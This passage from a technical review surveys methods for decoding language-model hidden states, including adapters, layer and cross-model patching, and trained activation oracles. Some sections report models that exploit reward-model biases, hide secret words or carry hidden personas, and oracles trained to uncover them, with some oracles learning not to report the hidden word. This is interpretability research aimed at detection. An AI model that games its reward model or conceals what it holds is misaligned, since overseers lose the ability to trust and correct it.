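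The rule that simple adapters transfer better holds less well in Gemma-2-9B. A scale and bias trained on topics scored 17.1% on features in that model, compared with 28.5% for no adapter, and adding a low-rank matrix raised the score to 26.1%. A scale and bias are also not always enough for the data they were trained on, and how well they work seems to depend on the model. On topics, they scored 79.4% in Llama, 46.9% in Gemma and 8.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the full matrix reached 52.6%.

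For transfer between layers, Pepper and colleagues trained one scale-and-bias adapter on features from all 32 layers of Llama and compared it with 32 adapters, each for a single layer. The hit rate was 65.7% with the shared adapter, 64.7% with the separate ones, and 41.0% without an adapter. These rates count a success at any of four lengths, so they are not comparable with the table above. The result surprised Pepper and colleagues, who take it as a sign that directions keep their meaning well from layer to layer.

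The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because this type of adapter cannot rotate vectors. Even if a feature's direction drifted between layers 5 and 25, a separate adapter for each layer could not correct the drift, so it would have no advantage over a shared one. The score without an adapter is better evidence. When features from all depths were inserted at the embedding layer without rotation, at least one of four attempts produced a fitting conversation 41% of the time.

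Pepper and colleagues also tested the adapters on ordinary hidden states, using two-hop questions like those in *Hopping Too Late*. They selected 500 questions that Llama answered correctly without writing out its reasoning, and decoded the state at every layer and at 20 token positions, ten times each. The bridge entity appeared at least once for 91.0% of the questions with a scale and bias trained on topics, and for 56.4% without an adapter. This is a very lenient test, since one success in 6,400 attempts was enough. The share of all outputs that named the bridge entity is more informative. On questions where both methods succeeded, it was 4.26% with the adapter and 0.38% without it. The adapter also worked over a wider range of layers.

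### What the bias may be doing

The bias may correct a mismatch. Vectors from layer 19 may all lie in the wrong region for the embedding layer, and adding the same vector to each would move them closer to the right region. Alternatively, the bias may work as part of the prompt. It sits in the position of a token, so training can turn it into an instruction to write the kind of description found in the training data.

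Several results favour the second explanation. If the inserted vector is zero, only the bias enters the model. After training on Llama Scope features, the bias alone produced "references to specific locations and their characteristics", a typical feature label. After training on topics, it produced "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin".

In another test, Pepper and colleagues put all the training labels in capital letters. All the outputs were in capitals at a scale of 0.5, 80% at 2.1, and 1.4% at 5.5. As the scale α grows, the direction of α·v + b moves from b towards v, so the format evidently comes from the bias b. The hit rate was 13% at a scale of 0.5, 43% at 2.1, and 25% at 5.5. The content therefore comes mainly from v, but also depends somewhat on the bias.

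A low-rank adapter with a rank-4 matrix and a bias, but no scaled copy, passes on only four numbers about each vector. It reached a loss of 2.00 on features, compared with 1.79 for the adapter that passes on all 4,096 coordinates. Most of the drop from 4.83 must therefore come from matching the style and common subjects of the labels, which requires very little information about the individual vector.

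This also affects how to interpret the finding that the bias accounts for about 85% of the improvement. That figure refers to the loss, which a well-formatted but wrong description can lower considerably. Hit rates depend less on format, and they show a smaller gap on Llama Scope features, with 30.1% for no adapter and 46.1% for a scale and bias.

Norm-matched addition has the same form as a scale and bias, with the placeholder's own state as the bias b. This bias is untrained and represents a question mark or an "x". It would probably do more harm than good in a frozen decoder, but fine-tuning can adapt a decoder to it.

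A bias also changes the effect of a wrong length. In the experiments of Kharlapenko and colleagues, which had no bias, high scales gave generic explanations. With a trained bias, low scales give generic explanations, because the inserted vector is then mostly the bias. In an example from Pepper and colleagues, using a larger Llama model, the description of one feature was "Syntactic formatting patterns in programming languages" at a scale of 0.5 and "SIMD instruction patterns in assembly code" at 1.3. The broad description was better for recognising texts in which the feature is active, and the narrow one was better for writing new texts that activate it. They picked this example from the features where the two measures disagreed most, but it shows that the best length can depend on what the description is for.

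### Patching between models

Ghandeharioun and colleagues moved states from Vicuna 7B to Vicuna 13B, and from Pythia 6.9B to Pythia 12B. They used linear regression on 10,000 text excerpts to fit affine maps from the smaller model's layers to the larger model's layers. They then repeated their next-token test with the converted states.

The best pairs of layers reached a precision (the share of matching predictions) of about 0.7 for Vicuna and 0.8 for Pythia. Early target layers worked best, and precision was consistently higher when the source and target layers had the same index. Vicuna 13B generally described entities better from Vicuna 7B's states than Vicuna 7B did. Pythia 12B showed no such advantage, but it was also worse than Pythia 6.9B when each model used its own states. An affine map corrects length and direction together, so these results do not show how much each correction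 contributed.

*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) separated the two. Zhang and Xin gave Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M the same multi-hop question, converted the smaller model's states at block index 8 with a linear map, and inserted them at index 16 of the larger model. Each layer is about two thirds of the way up its model. They trained the map on normalised states, and its output had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the larger model's own states, measured after normalisation.

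Training on normalised states left the converted vectors with an average norm of 0.85, while the states they replaced had a norm of 68.7, about 81 times as large. Zhang and Xin therefore also tested the converted vectors rescaled to the larger model's norm. They used 396 questions and counted an answer as correct if it contained the right word or phrase.

| What the larger model received | Correct answers |
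|---|---|
| Its own states, no insertion | 8.8% |
| Its own states, reinserted | 8.8% |
| Converted states, norm 0.85 | 0.3% |
| Converted states, rescaled | 0.8% |
| Zero vectors | 0.3% |
| Random vectors of the right norm | 0.0% |
| Converted states from other questions | 0.6% |

Without rescaling, the converted states did no better than zero vectors, as expected for vectors so short that the next update outweighs them. Rescaling raised the number of correct answers from about one to about three, compared with 35 without any insertion. Adding the converted state to the existing one at a scale of 0.01 gave 9.3% correct answers, within the margin of error of no insertion. The addition can't have been much more than 1% of the existing state's length, so it probably neither helped nor hurt.

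A cosine similarity of 0.97, an angle of about 13 degrees, was surprisingly far from good enough. The hidden states of one layer often share a large component, and a map that reproduces it will score a high cosine whatever it does with the rest. The part that distinguishes one question from another may lie mostly within the remaining 13 degrees. The results fit this explanation, since states from the wrong questions did about as well as states from the right ones. The insertion was also harsher than in Patchscopes. It apparently replaced the states at every position of the prompt, since the method required both models to split the text into the same tokens.

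The models were weak, so the experiment could detect damage much more easily than a benefit. The larger one answered fewer than one question in eleven correctly, and text written by the smaller model did not help it either (8.3%). Zhang and Xin conclude that a map should be trained on how well the receiving model uses the result, not on how closely the result resembles that model's own states. Pepper and colleagues train their adapters this way.

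### The right length in the wrong direction

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* does the opposite, keeping the vector's length but corrupting its direction. The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and school-level arithmetic problems. It copied the state of one token from a run in which the model reasoned step by step, and inserted it at the same layer of a run in which the prompt asked for only the answer, replacing the state at the last position. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one of these patches led to the right answer.

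As a control, the paper repeats successful patches with a modified vector:

ṽ = ‖v‖ · (a·v/‖v‖ + √(1 − a²)·u)

Here u is a random unit vector perpendicular to v. The modified vector always has the same length as v, and a is its cosine similarity with v.

| Cosine similarity with the original | Angle | Patches that still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 100% |
| 0.75 | 41° | 82.5% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 67.0% |
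| 0.25 | 76° | 33.3% |
| 0 | 90° | 20.7% |

The control covered only patches that had succeeded with the original vector, about 65,000 of them from 100 problems. The success rate in the first row is therefore 100% by definition, and any change to the vector could only lower it. The paper left out failed patches because random noise might have turned some of them into successes, but including them would have allowed a fairer comparison of the success rates of real and random vectors on the same patches.

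Even so, a vector of the right length is not enough. Most patches failed when the direction was random, and the success rate fell steadily as the angle grew. The 20.7% that still succeeded may include problems the model can answer without help. A random vector might also disrupt the instruction to give only the answer, so the model starts to reason.

In this experiment, 82.5% of the patches survived a directional error of 41 degrees, while in the Pythia experiment an error of 13 degrees ruined nearly everything. Random noise in thousands of dimensions adds only a little to any one feature, so the original features remain the strongest. A trained map makes systematic errors and can lose the same small but important component every time. The number of patched positions also matters, because when only one of many states is noisy, the model can still use the rest of the prompt. Cosine similarity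 is therefore a poor guide to whether a transplant will work unless the kind of error is also known.

### How much of the mismatch is length

Two of these studies allow a rough comparison, shown in the table, between the improvement from correcting length alone and the improvement from the best adapter or, for Pythia, from the model's own states.

| Setting | Without correction | Length corrected | Best result | Share due to length |
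|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, features (loss) | 4.83 | 4.54 | 1.62 | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, topics (loss) | 3.86 | 3.52 | 1.16 | 12% |
| Gemma-2-9B, features (loss) | 5.48 | 5.45 | 1.88 | under 1% |
| Pythia-160M to 410M (correct answers) | 0.25% | 0.76% | 8.84% | 6% |

The shares for Llama and Gemma probably understate the role of length, because the adapters used one length for all vectors, although different vectors need different lengths, and because much of the remaining improvement in loss comes from the format of the labels. The work on self-explanation suggests that length matters more for features than these shares indicate, since the same direction could produce a correct, contradictory or empty explanation depending on its scale.

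Adjusting a vector's length also matters more once its direction is right. On topics, trying six lengths and keeping the best result raised the success rate from 0.04% to 1.3% without an adapter, and from 82.9% to 93.7% with the full matrix. Part of each gain comes from having six attempts instead of one. Without an adapter, almost no topic vector was readable at any of the six lengths, so length was not the main obstacle.

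None of the rows covers the simplest transplant, an ordinary hidden state moved between distant layers of one frozen model. The chain-of-thought patches stayed at the same layer, so their length needed no correction. The affine maps in *Patchscopes* changed both length and direction. In the two-hop test, states from every layer of Llama were inserted at the embedding layer, but the published results compare using no adapter with using a scale and a bias together. Running the same test with a scale alone would show how much of the elevenfold difference in detection comes from length.

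## Experiments with decoders trained to read activations

A researcher can correct a mismatch by choosing other layers, changing the vector, or fine-tuning the decoder. Fine-tuning inserts states from a chosen source layer at a chosen target layer thousands of times and updates the decoder's weights to improve its answers. The decoder can therefore learn to use vectors whose length or direction would otherwise be unsuitable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits such training with addressing the out-of-distribution problem of Patchscopes. The researcher chooses the layers before training, and properly testing another pair requires training another decoder.

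Training the decoder can reduce mismatch, but it cannot supply information that a state lacks, and a state inserted near the top of the decoder still has few blocks left to process it. Comparing trained decoders therefore helps to separate mismatch from these other limits.

### LatentQA's comparison of layer pairs

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a decoder that answers open-ended questions about the original model's states. Their training examples combine an instruction with an ordinary message, such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" The original model's states replace those of a row of question marks in the decoder's prompt. The decoder is also given a question, such as "How will the assistant speak?", and learns to answer "Like a pirate". In many examples they inserted only the message's states, so the decoder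 had to rely on what attention carried from the instruction to the message.

To choose the layers, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained a decoder for each of 25 pairs of source and target layers on the same data and measured its loss on new instructions. The table shows the results from the conference version of the paper. A loss of 1.013 corresponds to a typical probability of 36% for each token of the correct answer, and a loss of 1.564 to 21%.

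| Target layer | Source 0 | Source 7 | Source 15 | Source 22 | Source 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.165 | 1.114 | 1.013 | 1.039 | 1.067 |
| 7 | 1.277 | 1.024 | 1.017 | 1.049 | 1.084 |
| 15 | 1.374 | 1.119 | 1.076 | 1.102 | 1.129 |
| 22 | 1.435 | 1.222 | 1.171 | 1.168 | 1.176 |
| 30 | 1.564 | 1.311 | 1.269 | 1.268 | 1.261 |

Inserting states at a late layer worked badly with every source layer, even after training. Mismatch between the source and target layers cannot be the main reason, because states from layer 30 gave a loss of 1.261 at layer 30, where they fit perfectly, and only 1.067 at layer 0, where they fit worst. Pan and colleagues chose layer 0 as the target because it leaves the decoder the most steps for processing the state, and the results in the table support that reasoning.

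A mismatch between source and target layers had only a small effect. At target layers 15, 22 and 30, the best source was the same layer, but its advantage over the next best was only between 0.003 and 0.026. Moving states from layer 15 to layer 0 did no visible harm. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that these two layers have different distributions of states, but say that the decoder learns to handle the difference.

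States from layer 7 are an exception, with a loss of 1.024 when injected at layer 7 and 1.114 when injected at layer 0. Vector length might explain this. If norms in this model grow with depth, a layer-7 state is shorter than a layer-15 state, so the decoder's early blocks would change it more before it reached the layers that can use it. The exception could also be chance, because the table gives only one loss per pair and doesn't show how much losses vary between training runs. For the same reason, the best pair (1.013) is not clearly better than layer 15 into layer 7 (1.017) or layer 7 into layer 7 (1.024).

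The pair with both layers at 0 is a useful baseline because states at the bottom of the model contain little beyond the tokens themselves, so this decoder received something close to the source text. Its loss of 1.165 suggests that middle-layer states made the answers easier to predict than the text alone.

On six kinds of attribute question from *Patchscopes*, the trained decoder averaged 70% and the untrained one 32%. Pan and colleagues had trained the decoder only on layer 15, but these averages cover the first 15 source layers, so it could read other layers without further training.

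Correcting the mismatch is only one possible source of this gain. Training also familiarized the decoder with questions about inserted states and taught it to answer them in the right form. In the control by Li and colleagues, a model given the source text answered such questions as well as a trained decoder.

In a harder test, the trained decoder had to identify the hidden persona that a system prompt had given to Gemma-3-4B. It identified 90% of an easier set of personas and 80% of a harder set. *SelfIE*, which uses no training, identified 24% and 16%. GPT-4 scored 76% on both sets when it read the whole conversation, including Gemma's replies, whereas the decoder received only states from the user's part. Reconstructing the user's messages would therefore not have been enough to match the decoder's accuracy.

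Untrained decoding can also fail because of the prompt. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) inserted averaged states from scientific documents into Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When the prompt was the opening of a scientific abstract, the model produced some relevant text, but 100 of 500 outputs became repetitive. The paper reports that LatentQA, its intended trained baseline, could not be reproduced from the released code and checkpoint. Other groups have since trained working decoders on the LatentQA dataset, so the problem may be with the release rather than the method.

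### Several source layers and one point of insertion

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a single decoder that could read states from different depths and answer many kinds of question. They trained their activation oracles on about a million examples, which included LatentQA's questions, yes-or-no classification tasks, and tasks that involved predicting the words before or after the inserted states. The states came in equal shares from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way up the inspected model.

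The prompt gives the source layer (for example, "Layer 18:"), then question marks as placeholders, then the question. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* also names the source layer in its prompts. This label lets the decoder learn a different correction for each layer. It may not be necessary, since LatentQA's decoder had no label and still read activations from layers it was not trained on.

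Karvonen and colleagues compared inserting vectors after the first block with inserting them after the second. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They expected these matrices to integrate a vector more easily when it was inserted further from the embedding. In Llama-3.3-70B, inserting after the second block gave about 10% lower training loss. They saw no significant difference in Qwen3-8B or Gemma-2-9B.

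They compared task scores only for the Llama model, on three tasks, and found the 1–11% difference mentioned earlier. The comparison within that model is direct, but it covers only these two positions. LatentQA's grid doesn't conflict with this result, because Pan and colleagues tested layers 0 and 7 but none between them, and their losses at those two layers were almost equal for states from layer 15.

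### Why the oracles add the vector

Karvonen and colleagues stopped using LatentQA's replacement method because of the growth, described earlier, in the placeholder states it discards. With insertion after the second block, these states grew by as much as 100,000-fold. All the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tested showed this extreme growth.

They do not explain the growth, but a likely reason is that nothing in training limits it. When the vector is inserted after the first block, no later computation uses that block's output at the placeholder, so the output's length cannot affect the loss. When the vector is inserted after the second block, other positions can attend to the first block's output at the placeholder, but only after normalisation has removed its length. The second block's output at the placeholder is discarded. Training changes the weights to improve the results at other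 positions, and those changes can also make the placeholder's state grow.

This would explain why the states could grow, but not why the growth in the second block was 5,000 times as large as in the first. The feed-forward mechanism behind first-token outliers might explain the difference, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test this.

Norm-matched addition creates a training incentive to keep the placeholder's state at a normal length. The method scales the inserted vector to the state's length and adds it to the state. If the state grew 100,000-fold, the sum would too, and the outputs of later blocks would be too small to change the sum's direction. The decoder could then hardly process the vector, and the loss would rise.

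Karvonen and colleagues report no comparison in which addition gave better answers than replacement. It is also unclear how much harm the growth did, because the insertion removes the oversized state before later blocks can use it. LatentQA's decoder worked well with replacement.

The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 also used replacement, inserting a vector of fixed length at layer 0, so growth in the placeholder's own state would not affect the inserted vector. The researchers also trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, took states from only one middle layer, and changed the prompt and the data. Because of these other differences, we can't tell from this oracle's results whether replacement or addition is better.

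### Which source depth works best

Karvonen and colleagues trained on states from three depths but used those from 50% depth in their main evaluations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tested whether another depth would be better for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Every decoder in the comparison trained on 50 million tokens at the same learning rate, and the researchers repeated runs with different random seeds. They scored the decoders on 11 tests and adjusted the scores for chance.

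The best single source was layer 22, at 62% depth, which scored 0.025 higher than layer 18. Giving the decoder five adjacent layers, 21 to 25, produced a gain of 0.05. Changing the training data had a larger effect than changing the source layer. Replacing only LatentQA's questions with a new conversational dataset raised the score from 0.244 with the original training recipe to 0.310.

This is the best-controlled comparison of source depth in a trained decoder, but the gain from five layers may come either from different information in neighbouring layers or from giving the decoder five times as many vectors. The same paper found that hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of token positions supplied. On a test of whether the model was about to revise its reasoning, the original oracle's score rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when it received the last 50 positions instead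 of one. A fairer comparison would give one decoder five layers at each position and another five times as many positions from layer 22.

The best depth also depends on the inspected model. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* tested whether four oracles could name a secret word from the states of models fine-tuned to hint at the word without naming it. Each oracle had been trained on states from 25%, 50% and 75% depth, but the test covered every layer, with 100 samples per layer.

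| Inspected model | Number of layers | Training layers | Best training layer's accuracy | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 9, 18, 27 | 47% | 50% (layer 28) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | 16, 32, 48 | 35% | 38% (layer 51) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 10, 21, 31 | 28% | 33% (layer 13) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 15, 31, 46 | 53% | 56% (layer 40) |

The oracles could read many layers that were absent from their training, even though the prompt identified each one by a number that had not appeared as a label in training. In all four models, the highest accuracy came from layers outside the training set, but the lead was only 3 to 5 percentage points. With 100 samples, the standard error is about 5 points, and the highest of several dozen noisy scores tends to be too high, so these differences do not show that the layers outside the training set were better.

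The differences between depths are much larger. In the paper's main text, accuracy for Qwen3.6-27B is 6% with states from 50% depth (layer 32) and 41% with states from 75% depth. Random guessing among the 20 secret words would score 5%. The oracle had trained on layer 32, so it was familiar with states from that layer. Gemma-2-9B showed the reverse pattern. The word was readable between about 24% and 50% depth, and accuracy fell in the second half of the model, although the oracle had also trained on layer 31.

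Such failures suggest that the states at those layers contain little usable information about the secret word. They are better evidence than an untrained decoder's failure would be, because training has removed at least part of the mismatch. Still, these results come from one task. The 62% depth that worked best for Qwen3-8B on a broad set of tests would be a poor choice for finding secret words in Gemma-2-9B.

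The best source layer can also depend on what the researcher is looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of a reward model, a system that scores a model's answers during training. Descriptions from a decoder trained on states from just below the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias, while those from a decoder trained on states two thirds of the way up did not, though they often mentioned individual biases, such as a preference for adding chocolate to recipes. This agrees with earlier work on the same model, which found features for reward-model bias near the middle but not at later layers.

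### Replacing a token embedding

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train their decoders as part of what they call natural language autoencoders. One language model describes a state in words, and a second model tries to reconstruct the state from the description. The first model is rewarded for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, so training needs no labelled answers. As described earlier, the state is scaled to a constant length α and replaces a token's embedding in the first model.

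Given such a vector, an untrained copy of the model wrote nonsensical descriptions, and training from that starting point was unstable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the decoder to produce Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each state. The reconstructions typically accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the states after this stage, and 60–80% after the main training. The untrained copy's failure shows how unsuitable a state from a middle-to-late layer can be at the embedding layer of an unmodified model, at least in this set-up.

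To choose α, they trained decoders at different scales, once with the correct summaries and once with the summaries randomly reassigned to other states. They then compared the final losses:

gap(α) = loss with reassigned summaries − loss with correct summaries

If the decoder obtains no information from the inserted vector, the correct summaries are no easier to predict than the others and the gap is near zero. A large gap means that the vector helps. The measure is imperfect, because a large α can also change the loss at the start of training, but the best value was fairly stable across models. It was close to the 75th percentile of the norms at the source layer:

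α ≈ 75th percentile of ‖h(ℓ)‖

This length is much greater than that of a normal token embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a long vector passes through the early blocks almost unchanged until it reaches layers whose weights can use it. They have not studied the mechanism closely, but the idea is consistent with how excess length affects a block's update. The sweep used fine-tuned decoders, whose early blocks could in principle have learned to use a shorter vector. A large α still worked best, which suggests that decoders learn more easily when the vector stays almost unchanged until the later layers.

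Their 75th-percentile rule gives the inserted vector a length that is normal, or slightly high, for the source layer, so most states keep roughly the length they had. Activation oracles instead use norm matching, which gives the vector a length that is normal for the target layer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried passing the state through a trainable affine map before inserting it. This improved performance slightly in informal experiments, and they weakly recommend it. The gain may be small because a trained decoder already corrects much of the mismatch, leaving less for an adapter to correct than in the frozen models of Pepper and colleagues.

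### Embedding replacement against norm-matched addition

*Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that embedding replacement did worse than norm-matched addition after the second block. On Qwen3-8B, every run that used the method of natural language autoencoders performed significantly worse. The researchers describe this as an observation from their runs, not a formal ablation, and give no scores.

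The two methods differ in whether they replace the existing vector or add to it, in the depth at which they insert, and in how they set the inserted vector's length. A badly chosen α could account for much of the result, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their decoders were sensitive to it. The training goals also differ, because the oracles learn to answer questions while the autoencoders learn to describe a state well enough for another model to reconstruct it.

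Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained good reconstructions with embedding replacement in several Claude models and in Gemma-3-27B. This shows that replacement can work after enough training, but not that it works better than adding the vector at a later layer. A fair comparison would require training decoders with replacement and with addition at both depths, and tuning the scale separately for each combination.

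The evidence on the strength of norm-matched addition is better. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tested doubling the strength in a controlled comparison, with the paper's other improvements already in place and the amount of training held fixed. Doubling it raised the hallucination score by six points, where a higher score means the decoder hallucinates less. The score averages four tests, including identifying the subject of the problem the model is working on and avoiding obviously wrong claims.

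In both this experiment and the scale sweep for natural language autoencoders, vectors longer than the target layer normally contains worked better. But when the vector is added to the existing activation instead of replacing it, the gain could also come from the vector making up more of the sum, so the two results may have different causes.

A trained decoder's answers can be fairly stable when the strength changes after training. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* asked its four oracles for the secret word at five strengths from 0.5 to 1.5 and took the most common answer. This was correct about as often as the answer at the normal strength of 1 (41.8% versus 41.4% in Qwen3-8B, for example). The paper reports only the combined answer, so the experiment does not show which strength is best.

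Agreement across the five strengths also helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones in three of the four oracles. For Qwen3-8B, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher agreement score than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 76% of the time, with ties counted as half. For Gemma-2-9B, the figure was 50%, no better than chance. Varying the strength could therefore help check answers from some decoders.

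### When the decoder learns not to report something

Training can also cause failures unrelated to the choice of layers. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) studied oracles for versions of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five secret words. They trained some oracles on states from the original model and others on states from a model that was already hiding a word.

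For models that gave hints and had been trained only on the word game, the oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word scored 71%, and those trained on a model with the same secret word did worst, at 35%.

The source layer was always 18, so source depth cannot explain these differences. The insertion followed the method of Karvonen and colleagues, which inserts activations after the second block. These oracles are therefore probably not an example of same-layer insertion, even though the paper describes layer 18 as fixed throughout. For trained decoders, the clearest evidence on same-layer insertion remains the diagonal of LatentQA's grid.

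Linear classifiers could still find the secret word in the states of the oracles that failed, and Bersia and Gaintseva traced the failure to changes that training had made in the middle and later layers. The oracle probably learned to ignore the secret word because the word left a trace in nearly all the training states but was hardly ever part of the right answer.

Low scores at particular depths are harder to interpret because a trained decoder may have learned to leave out information it receives, though training makes it less likely to fail because a vector has the wrong length or direction. The oracle was almost never right at layer 32 of Qwen3.6-27B. Testing a linear classifier on secret-word models outside its training data could help show whether the state at that layer lacks the word or the oracle fails to report it.

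## Comparisons across model sizes

Larger models usually have more layers, so each layer may change the state less, and more layers remain to process a state after it is inserted. For both reasons, a mismatch between source and target layers should matter less in a larger model. Most comparisons across sizes don't test this directly because they measure the quality of the descriptions, and a larger model may write better descriptions whether or not the layers match.

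A direct test needs two accuracies for each model: one with the state inserted at a layer it suits, and one with a state from a distant layer. The share of accuracy that the mismatch costs is

loss = 1 − A(mismatched) / A(matched)

If a small model scores 40% and 20% in these two conditions and a large one scores 80% and 40%, the large model is twice as accurate but no more tolerant, since both lose half their accuracy. Tolerance can also mean that a model gives correct descriptions over a wider range of injection scales, even when the vector's length is wrong.

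### Instruction following in Llama 2

Chen and colleagues compared the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2-Chat on their TextWorld questions, and the two smaller models scored lower. Much of the difference came from answers that ignored the question. The inspection prompt told the model to choose strictly between two conditions of an object, but the 7B model gave some other answer 27.17% of the time, the 13B model 17.68% and the 70B model 3.84%. Without these answers, the smaller models were about as accurate as the largest.

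This effect can produce a 16-point gap between models that read the state equally well. If all three models named the right condition in 70% of the answers that follow the instruction, their overall scores would be 51%, 58% and 67%.

Removing the answers that ignore the instruction could also hide a real difference in tolerance. A vector poorly suited to its layer may itself cause such answers, and if this happens more often in small models, filtering removes failures that a test of tolerance should count. Asking the same questions with the game's text in the prompt and no inserted state would show how often each model ignores the instruction anyway.

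Differences between model sizes are also hard to detect with this test, because even the 70B model scored only 10 to 30 points above chance. Chen and colleagues varied the target layer only in the 70B model, so their comparison of sizes does not show which model's score drops most when the source and target layers are far apart.

### When the larger model describes worse

Pythia 12B described entities worse than Pythia 6.9B when each model read its own states. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the larger model may be biased towards generating output at the expense of processing its input. The source and target layers were the same, so the result doesn't show how well either model tolerates a mismatch between them.

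Results from Biran and colleagues support the same conclusion. On the two-hop questions that each Pythia model failed, they could decode the bridge entity at the end of the first hop in 78% of cases for the 6.9B model and 61% for the 12B model, even though the larger model's four extra layers allowed more combinations of source and target layers that could succeed. The questions differed between the models, but the gap is too large to be sampling noise.

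The Vicuna comparison gives the opposite result and is better designed, because both decoders read Vicuna 7B's states. Vicuna 13B's advantage must therefore come from the decoder or from the map that converted the vectors. In the secret-word test from *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, the larger oracle did better in the Gemma pair and worse in the Qwen pair, though each pair mixed two generations of models. Size alone is evidently a poor predictor of how well a model describes states.

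### Back-patching and the number of layer pairs

Back-patching, which returns a late state to an earlier layer of the same prompt, comes closer to testing tolerance for layer mismatch because the source and target layers always differ. The table shows the share of failed two-hop questions that Biran and colleagues recovered this way. The number of layer pairs is based on the assumption that they tried every target layer below every source layer.

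| Model | Layers | Layer pairs | Failed questions | Recovered at "Imagine" | Recovered at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 496 | 351 | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 780 | 413 | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 496 | 371 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 3,160 | 595 | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 496 | 202 | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 630 | 372 | 63.2% | 61.8% |

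Recovery was higher in the larger Llama 3 model and lower in the larger Llama 2 model. In Pythia, the larger model did worse at one position and better at the other, but both differences are within sampling error because there were so few questions.

The share of questions recovered in Llama 3 rose sharply, from 38.8% in the 8B model to 57.3% in the 70B model, but one successful layer pair was enough to recover a question, and the 70B model had 6.4 times as many pairs. If pairs were independent and each succeeded at the rate that fits the 8B result, the 70B model's 3,160 pairs would recover 96% of the questions. This calculation overstates the effect of the extra pairs because neighbouring pairs produce similar results. Still, the extra pairs could account for the whole increase, even if a typical pair worked no more often in the larger model.

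More layer pairs don't guarantee a higher score. Llama 2 13B had 57% more pairs than the 7B model but recovered fewer questions. Each model was also tested on the questions it had failed, so the 70B model's questions may have been easier or harder to repair than the 8B model's. A fairer comparison would use the same questions and the same relative layer depths in every model, such as a source layer 60% of the way up and a target layer 20% of the way up.

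### Self-interpretation in Qwen and Llama

Pepper and colleagues found the clearest improvement with size, testing Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they collected topic vectors from the middle half of the layers and trained one adapter (a full matrix plus a bias) to convert them for insertion at the embedding layer. The adapter's input did not include the vector's source layer. They measured how often the right topic was among the 100 nearest to the generated description, out of about 50,000 topics.

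Larger models know more about most topics, so a rising score could simply reflect better knowledge. Pepper and colleagues therefore set a ceiling with a task modelled on the game Taboo, in which the model describes a topic without using its name, and scored these descriptions in the same way. The Taboo score levelled off at an intermediate size, while the score for decoded vectors kept rising up to 72B and closed part of the gap. The trend was the same when they counted only the nearest topic. They also compared the models on the 1,559 topics that all four could describe well enough for the right topic to rank first.

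A decoder can score above the Taboo ceiling because it may output the topic's name, which makes the topic easy to find, while the Taboo prompt forbids this. Breaking this rule would also raise a model's Taboo score, so if small models broke it more often, their ceilings would be too high and their gaps too wide.

A full-matrix adapter has more parameters in a wider model, which could explain some of the improvement. However, the 14B and 32B models both have 5,120-dimensional vectors, so their adapters each have 26.2 million trained parameters. Adapter size therefore cannot explain why the 32B model did better on average across the middle layers.

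The order reverses if each model uses only its best layer. The nearest topic was then correct 39.9% of the time in the 14B model and 32.3% in the 32B model. The 32B model's best layer was layer 24 of 64, at 38% depth, while the best layers of the other models were at 63–73%. Pepper and colleagues suggest that the extra layers of the 32B model mostly refine its output. A source depth that suits one model size can be a poor choice for another in the same family.

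None of this shows greater tolerance, because the adapter had learned to correct the mismatch before the vector entered the model. Decoding without an adapter would be a better test, but it found the right topic among the nearest 100 less than 2% of the time at every size, which is too close to zero to show a difference in tolerance. The vectors also had a length of 1, which may have been far too short. In Llama-3.1-8B, trying six lengths and keeping the best result raised the same measure from 0.9% to 17.2%.

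Pepper and colleagues' Llama results include a more informative test without an adapter. They took feature directions from layer 19 of the 32-layer 8B model and layer 50 of the 80-layer 70B model, which are at similar relative depths, and inserted each into its own model's embedding layer. The table compares hit rates, the share of test conversations that activated the feature.

| Source of the description | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
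|---|---|---|
| Decoding without an adapter | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Decoding with a scale and a bias | 59.2% | 66.8% |
| Existing automatic labels | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| Existing labels and paraphrases | 56.1% | 60.4% |

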